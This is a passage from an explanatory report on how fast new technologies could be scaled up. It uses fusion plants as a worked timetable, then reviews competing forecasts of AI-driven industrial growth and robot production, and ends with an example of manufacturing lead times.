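Existing tritium stocks could start the first few plants. After that, if plants bred barely enough tritium to replace what they used, the fuel shortage would hold back the whole industry, and more money could do little about it until engineers improved the breeding system.

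**Materials.** Neutrons carry about 80% of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion. They knock atoms out of place in the surrounding metal, which gradually makes it brittle. No existing test facility fully reproduces these conditions, but engineers are building an accelerator in Granada, Spain, to do so. In the 2026 survey, 57% of companies named neutron-resistant materials as a long-term challenge, more than named any other.

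A plant can work with parts that wear out if operators can replace them quickly. Suppose the inner wall lasts two years and replacing it takes six months. The plant could then run at most 80% of the time, and a fleet would need about an eighth more plants to produce the same power as one whose plants ran 90% of the time. Nobody will know the real figures until a plant has run for several years.

**Heavy components and electronics.** Fusion plants also need large forgings, vacuum vessels, steam turbines and transformers. Builders of other power plants compete for many of these, and buyers of large transformers often wait two to four years. CFS has more than 1,000 suppliers in over 30 countries and is asking many of SPARC's suppliers to expand for ARC. It says it had to find those suppliers almost from scratch, so ARC should be easier to supply than SPARC.

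Licensing may be a smaller obstacle for fusion in the United States than it was for fission. In 2023 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion machines under rules like those for particle accelerators, which state governments can often apply. Tennessee has already granted Type One Energy an initial operating licence, according to *Type One Energy Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

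In April 2026 CFS became the first fusion company to apply for a connection to a major American grid operator. A typical project completed in 2023 had waited nearly five years. With a similar wait, CFS could sell electricity in 2031, which fits its plan. Developers can shorten the wait by using the sites of old power stations. Type One has chosen the site of a retired coal plant, and Germany's Focused Energy has chosen that of a former nuclear plant.

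### A worked timetable

Suppose ARC works, and other developers build plants of the same size. A 400 MW plant that runs 90% of the time produces

0.4 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 3.2 TWh a year

The United States generates about 4,400 TWh a year. Supplying a tenth of that would take about 140 plants, so the fleet would have to double just over seven times after the first plant opened.

How fast it can double depends on how early builders start. If the fleet doubles every D years and a plant takes L years to build, the fleet L years from now will be 2^(L/D) times as large as today's. Builders must already have started all the extra plants. For each plant in operation, the number under construction is therefore

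2^(L/D) − 1

SPARC will have taken about six years to build. The table uses that figure and a faster one of four years.

| Doubling time | Years from first plant to 140 | Others under construction when the first opens, 4-year build | Same, 6-year build | Openings in the final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 | 15 | 63 | 70 |
| 2 years | 14 | 3 | 7 | 41 |
| 3 years | 21 | 1 or 2 | 3 | 29 |

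A one-year doubling time looks unrealistic. Builders would have to start at least 15 copies of a plant before anyone had switched on the original, and any serious fault in the design would affect them all. A government could accept that risk, as the US government did at Hanford, but a shortage of tritium might still prevent such rapid growth. If each plant needs 5 kg of tritium to start, it would have to breed about 9% more than it burns to start another within a year.

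Two years is possible if much goes right. Buyers would have to order several plants before the first had an operating record. A surplus of about 5% would be enough, even with the larger starting stock. Tape makers would also have to expand greatly. If each plant used as much tape as Proxima's, opening 41 plants a year would take the output of about 330 factories like the one Proxima is considering, at a cost of about €46 billion. ARC may need much less tape.

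Doubling every three years is the most plausible of these rates. It is close to the 25% a year at which new energy sources have typically grown in their early decades, and faster than nuclear power's share of French electricity rose between 1974 and 1985. Even at this rate, builders would have to start a second plant before the first opens.

If ARC opens in 2032, fusion would supply a tenth of the electricity America uses now by 2046 if capacity doubles every two years, or by 2053 if it doubles every three. A three-year pause to see how the first plant wears would move these dates to 2049 and 2056. Any delay to ARC would postpone them by the same amount. Rising demand matters less. If electricity use grows by 2% a year, fusion would take about one year longer to reach a tenth of the new total at the two-year rate.

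Success by several companies would help more, because starting from five working plants instead of one saves 2.3 doublings, or four and a half to seven years. But the companies are developing different machines, so experience and parts from one may be of little use to another.

The slow start would also make fusion look unimportant for years. If the number of plants doubled every two years, 16 would be running in 2040, eight years after the first, and they would supply about 1% of American electricity.

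### Why cost matters more than feasibility in the long run

A 2024 study by the MIT Energy Initiative found that fusion could supply from less than 10% to about 50% of the world's electricity in 2100 if governments cut emissions deeply, according to Hennick in *Funding the fusion revolution*. The estimate varies mainly with the assumed price of a plant. Fusion's share is 50% if plants cost $2,800 per kilowatt of capacity in 2050, and about 10% if they cost $11,300, as Green Building Africa reports.

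Construction speed alone would not keep fusion at 10% of the world's electricity until 2100. Generating a tenth of present electricity, about 3,100 TWh a year, would take nearly 1,000 plants, or ten doublings from a single plant. If each doubling took three years, the fleet would reach that size around 2062. A 10% share in 2100 would therefore mean that buyers chose other sources.

The price per kilowatt shows why they might. Suppose investors want 8% a year over 30 years and the plant runs 90% of the time. Repaying the construction cost then adds about $32 to each megawatt-hour in the cheap case and $127 in the expensive one, before any spending on staff, fuel or new parts. The cheap plant could compete in many markets, while the expensive one would lose to most other sources unless a customer specifically needed steady, clean power.

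Data-centre operators do have that need, and Hennick notes that they are willing to pay a premium, which could support the first few plants. But a fleet of 140 would have to sell to ordinary buyers.

It would also be possible to raise the total sum. At MIT's two prices, 140 plants would cost between $160 billion and $630 billion. Even the higher figure is less than the $755 billion that the five hyperscalers are forecast to spend in 2026. Investors would provide the money over two decades if they expected a good return, but the technical success of one plant would not lead them to expect one.

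Nobody yet knows what a fusion plant will cost. Type One's chief executive said that its latest funding should take the company about halfway to paying for its 400 MW plant. If he meant half of the total cost, the roughly $280 million that the company raised in its last two rounds implies a cost of about $1,400 per kilowatt, half of MIT's lowest figure. He probably meant half of only the part that Type One would pay itself.

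Building more plants may lower the price, but how much depends on the learning rate, which is the percentage by which the price falls with each doubling of the total built. If the first plant cost $11,300 per kilowatt, seven doublings would cut the price to about $2,400 at a learning rate of 20%, but only to $5,400 at 10%. The cost per unit of capacity of French fission reactors rose as more were built.

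## Forecasts of how fast an AI-derived invention could be built

The fusion timetable was based on people planning, ordering and building the plants. AI systems that can design a new device might also speed up manufacturing it, but forecasters disagree about how much. Some expect physical output to double every year once machines do all the work, while others expect economic change to take decades, however capable AI becomes.

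The most detailed forecasts are about robots. Capable robots would be a product of AI progress, and they could also help build whatever AI invents next.

### Robots made under human management

In Denain and Rivière's scenario, robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Ordinary engineers and managers still run the factories, and robots don't yet build other robots.

Their first method extrapolates from past growth. They expect factories to be making humanoids at a rate of about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, with output doubling every nine months. If demand then speeds up growth as much as past demand shocks did, output would reach 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

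Their second method, based on what production requires, gives lower figures. Retooling takes 6–10 months, and a new factory takes from 6 months in China to two years or more in the West, so building capacity would take up much of 2028.

Factories for humanoid robots would not be hard to staff, though some of the robots' parts are scarcer than workers. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of floor space, roughly that of 20 very large car plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that this would need 40,000 construction workers, then 40,000–120,000 people to run the lines.

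| Component | Humanoids a year if robot makers took the whole current supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gearboxes | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gearboxes | 1 million |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

The world makes about 3 million precision planetary gearboxes a year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids at the six per robot in Denain and Rivière's parts list. The real limit is lower because other industries also buy these gearboxes, and a robot with very dexterous hands could need three times as many. But suppliers can expand, since the parts need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could plausibly raise output 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand soared.

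The 2030 ranges given earlier, 1.5–3 million humanoids a year as clearly achievable and 5–10 million as plausible, are based on these limits. The lower range is cautious, because output would reach 3.2 million a year by 2030 if it kept doubling every nine months from 200,000, with no demand shock. The upper range requires output to double every six to eight months for three years, about as fast as American production of fighter planes and tanks grew in the Second World War.

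Drone production could scale up sooner because small workshops can make drones. Denain and Rivière think 100–200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030, compared with about 16 million in 2025.

### When AI also directs the work

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, drops the assumption of human management. The essay, which they call a rough research note, divides the growth of physical production into three stages.

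In the first stage, people still do the manual work but AI systems tell them how. A worker might wear a camera and microphone so that an AI can watch and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Each worker performs like the best | 2× |
| Each firm is as well run as the best | 3× |
| Office workers displaced by AI move into manual jobs | 2× |
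| Total | 12×, rounded to about 10× |

This estimate looks high. Producing ten times the output needs far more steel, electricity and machine time, which better advice can't supply. The factor of three for firms is also doubtful. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, a more detailed study that also expects very fast growth, reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as management. Closing that part of the gap would raise output by about 17%, far less than the 200% increase that a factor of three implies. The two sources may measure productivity differently, but probably not differently enough to explain the disagreement.

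In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and build more robots, along with the factories and parts they need. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the robot population would take to double with current physical technology:

- **From factories.** American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment. If all of that value went into new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.
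- **From wages.** A robot that works day and night might do $240,000 of work a year and cost $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of its factory, and building factories that fast would be very expensive. Allowing for both gives one to two years. Cheap AI labour in the robot factories might bring this back to about one.

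The paper's final estimate is about a year in the main text and "a few years" in the appendix. Neither estimate is very precise, and both leave out the time needed to convert today's economy to making robots.

The wage estimate also assumes that earnings from existing robots fund new ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that outside investors would rush to finance a machine that earned back its cost in under six months. Growth would then depend on how fast factories could build robots, as in Denain and Rivière's forecast.

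The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things almost atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that such machines might double in number within days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Fast self-copying is therefore physically possible, but nobody knows how to make machines that copy themselves this quickly and can also build a power station.

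### Counting what every industry needs

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses government data instead of these rough ratios. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He argues that this AI could also operate robots, so machines could do all physical work.

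His method uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. Combined with data on each industry's equipment, they show how fast an economy could grow if it put all its output into expanding its capacity.

For example, suppose that making $1 of machinery a year takes $1 of installed machines and 50 cents of steel, and that making the steel takes another $1 of machines. An economy with $2 of machines can then make $1 of new machines a year. Ignoring wear, its capital grows at a rate of 50% a year and doubles in about 1.4 years.

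Binder did the same calculation for 402 American industries, using 2017 tables, and found that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because there would be no workers to staff new factories, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If an automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months. Trammell and Korinek also conclude from economic theory that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth.

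The estimated doubling time doesn't depend much on the price of robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first of Binder's technical essays that the article draws on, it is still just over two years when robots and computing are ten times as expensive.

That essay's argument may be weaker for chips. A commenter argued that advanced chip production might be the main constraint because the industry is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but said he had not investigated this in detail.

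### The slow start

Before it could grow at Binder's maximum rate, the present economy would have to switch from making mostly consumer goods and services to making mostly machinery, metals and buildings. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* estimates how long that switch would take.

It begins with a simple model. Investors put a share *s* of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate *g*. If it takes κ dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, total output has doubled after

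T = ln(1 + κg/s) / g

Investment appears only inside the logarithm, so it has a weak effect on the doubling time. The economy doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of GDP, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1%.

The full model has 71 industries and a planner who chooses the fastest route without letting living standards fall. Binder uses the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table shows how long that output takes to grow, assuming new equipment starts work as soon as it is made.

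| Utilities' output | Factories keep present hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

At present working hours, the first doubling takes about four years and the second about two. An average construction delay of four to six months lengthens the first doubling in the day-and-night case from 2.4 years to about four. With a one-year delay and 30% of output going into investment, that doubling takes almost seven years.

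Electricity is slow to scale up because power plants need so much capital and the economy already uses so much power. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calls energy the most tightly constrained sector with current technology. A doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year. Solar capacity has recently grown faster, at 33% a year, but from a much smaller base.

Binder's forecast for robots is fairly close to Denain and Rivière's. In his model, the total number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year, while they think factories could make 5–15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if gearbox suppliers expanded aggressively. The two approaches diverge later, once robots have built enough factories and power plants to enlarge the whole economy.

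Binder makes the conservative assumption that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, but also the optimistic one that a planner knows what each industry will need. No real economy has such a planner, and companies often build too much of one thing and too little of another, as railway and telecoms investors did.

### The case for slower change

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity, will transform the economy over decades. They say even very rapid progress in AI would change the economy gradually, because new abilities first have to be turned into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work.

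Their main historical example is electric motors, which brought large gains only after owners redesigned their factories. The benefits were still hard to find in productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Each industry had to experiment to find new layouts and new ways of hiring and training.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators and cautious users to keep adoption slow wherever such errors are costly, and think this is often right.

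Their argument about experiments applies most directly to inventions. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of road tests only as far as safety allowed. Likewise, a more intelligent designer may propose a better drug, but patients in trials still need time to respond to it, and society won't allow unlimited testing on people.

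In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI can't remove these limits by improving itself, because the limits lie outside the AI. Their example is air traffic control, an institution that still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks.

Many AI researchers also seem to expect a long gap between ability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of labour. These answers are unstable, however. The median date for full automation had been 2164 a year earlier, and the wording of a question can move answers by 10 to 15 years.

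### Replies

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that they look at the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals may be slow to install an official AI system, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions.

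The group also doubts that learning has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so an AI that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need decades of road tests. This argument works well for skills, but less well for facts that can only be learned by waiting, such as whether a reactor wall becomes brittle after five years. The group concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where firms have to build robots or refit factories.

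Binder accepts that adoption and regulation will cause delay but thinks they can't prevent the boom. If one country banned automated factories, another would profit from building them and would soon have a far larger industrial base. Binder also argues that a few tasks machines can't do wouldn't hold growth back for long. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes most workers could learn the remaining task, which might be the hardest one.

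Even the fast forecasts include some delays that intelligence can't remove. Part 3 of Binder's series lists the time it takes for concrete to harden, furnace linings to cure and chip factories to reduce defects. But its fastest case assumes that AI eliminates all regulatory time, which is a prediction about governments that the input-output tables don't support.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions that each side makes before it starts calculating.

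| Issue | Fast forecasts | Slow forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities | It can do all human work, including physical work through robots | It does more and more tasks, while people move to the rest |
| Learning | It learns mostly in simulations and inside AI companies | It learns much of what it needs in real organisations, where mistakes are expensive |
| Who sets the pace | The boldest firms and countries | Institutions that have to reorganise or give permission |
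| What they measure | Physical output | Use and benefits across the economy |

Because of the last difference, both sides could be partly right. A country could double its output of machinery every year while its hospitals and courts changed slowly. Ajeya Cotra similarly argues in a debate with Narayanan (*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*) that the most conservative users determine when AI has taken over every job, but not when its first explosive effects appear.

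Narayanan also said in the debate that it would count against his view if skills learned in games and simulations carried over to open-ended tasks. He would find it very convincing if a small team built an agent that could reliably do something like shopping or planning a wedding, even slowly and at great expense. He would change many of his views if AI companies began letting AI make broad decisions, including about large sums of money.

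Events have moved some way in that direction. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. But programmers can easily test code and undo mistakes, so this is weaker evidence about factories or drug trials.

Denain and Rivière's assumptions fit a device that AI designs in the next few years better than Binder's do, because the device would enter an economy in which people still run most factories and regulators still issue permits. Yearly doubling of the whole economy becomes relevant only once machines can do nearly all the work.

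### One device made in four ways

A worked example can show where faster engineering would help. Suppose an AI system designs a generator that turns waste heat into electricity, and a laboratory builds one that works. Depending on its design, the generator could take any of four forms:

- a thin module that electronics firms can make in existing factories;
- a larger unit that a car-parts factory can make after retooling;
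- a machine that needs a new factory;
- an installation that builders assemble on site, like a power plant.

The clock starts when the laboratory unit works. First output means the first unit from a production line, or the first plant to run. A hundredfold increase means 100 times the capacity of the first line, or 100 plants. The example also assumes:

1. Money, buyers, staff and parts are always available.
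2. Engineers take 12 months to prepare the design for production, or 24 months for the on-site plant. AI cuts this time by three-quarters.
3. Factory-made versions need a six-month endurance test, which runs while the factory gets ready. AI can't shorten it.
4. The on-site plant needs 24 months of permits instead. Work on these starts at the same time as the design, and construction has to wait for both. AI can't shorten this either.
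5. Each addition to capacity has the lead time shown in the next table. AI shortens it through better planning.
6. For each unit of capacity in operation, investors order two more a year, and they begin ordering before the first has run.

The lead times for retooling and new factories come from Denain and Rivière. The forecasts with AI use their shortest time for retooling and 12 months for a new Western factory, which is the upper end of the usual range in China. The figures for existing factories and on-site plants are guesses, though the four-year figure matches the faster construction time in the fusion example.

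| Production method | Lead time | Lead time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existing factories | 3 months | 2 months |
| Retooled factories | 8 months | 6 months |
| New factories | 24 months | 12 months |
| Built on site | 48 months | 36 months |

Factory-made versions are first produced after the design time plus the longer of the test and the lead time. The on-site plant first produces output after the longer of the design time and the permits, plus the lead time. Growth then follows the earlier equation for an industry with construction delays, g = a·e^(−gL), with *a* set to 2. In the retooled case, this gives a doubling time of eight months, the same as for American fighter planes in the Second World War. Capacity reaches 100 times its starting level after ln(100)/g years.

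| Production method | First output | First output with AI | Hundredfold | Hundredfold with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing factories | 18 months | 9 months | 4.8 years | 3.7 years |
| Retooled factories | 20 months | 9 months | 6.2 years | 4.8 years |
| New factories | 3 years | 15 months | 10.7 years | 6.7 years |
| Built on site | 6 years | 5 years | 17.5 years | 14.6 years |

All times are measured from the laboratory proof. AI engineering at least halves the time to first output for the three factory-made versions, because much of that time is spent on design. In most cases it shortens the time for the hundredfold increase by less, because most of that period is spent adding capacity.

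With AI, the first two versions arrive after nine months because both have to wait for the endurance test. A longer test would make AI less useful. If the module were a medical device that needed a three-year trial, first output would take four years with ordinary engineering and three years and three months with AI.

New factories gain the most, but only because the example assumes that AI halves their construction time. Location could matter as much. Ordinary engineers who built each factory in nine months, as the best Chinese projects do, would reach the hundredfold increase in 6.5 years, slightly sooner than AI-assisted engineers in the West. Part 1 of Binder's series suggests that robot crews might eventually build a factory building in three to six months. If a complete factory took six months, the new-factory case would match the AI-assisted case with retooled factories.

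For the on-site plant, slow permitting would cancel most of the benefit of faster design. AI would finish the design in six months, but approval would take another 18 months. If a government cut permitting to six months without faster engineering, it would save no time, because the design would still take two years. With both changes, the first plant would be running after three and a half years instead of six.

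More money also shortens the growth phase by a larger proportion where lead times are short. If investors ordered four new units a year for each one in operation, instead of two, the growth phase with ordinary engineering would shrink from 3.3 years to 2.0 in existing factories and from 11.5 years to 9.0 for on-site plants.

The assumption that parts are always available is the most likely to fail. If the generator needed a part as scarce as the robots' gearboxes, its production would reach the hundredfold increase only after the part's makers had expanded too.

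The on-site case also requires unusual confidence from investors, because at the assumed rate of ordering, builders would have about four more plants under construction when the first one opened. If investors waited to see the first plant run before ordering any others, the hundredfold increase would take about 2.4 years longer with ordinary engineering, or almost 20 years in all.
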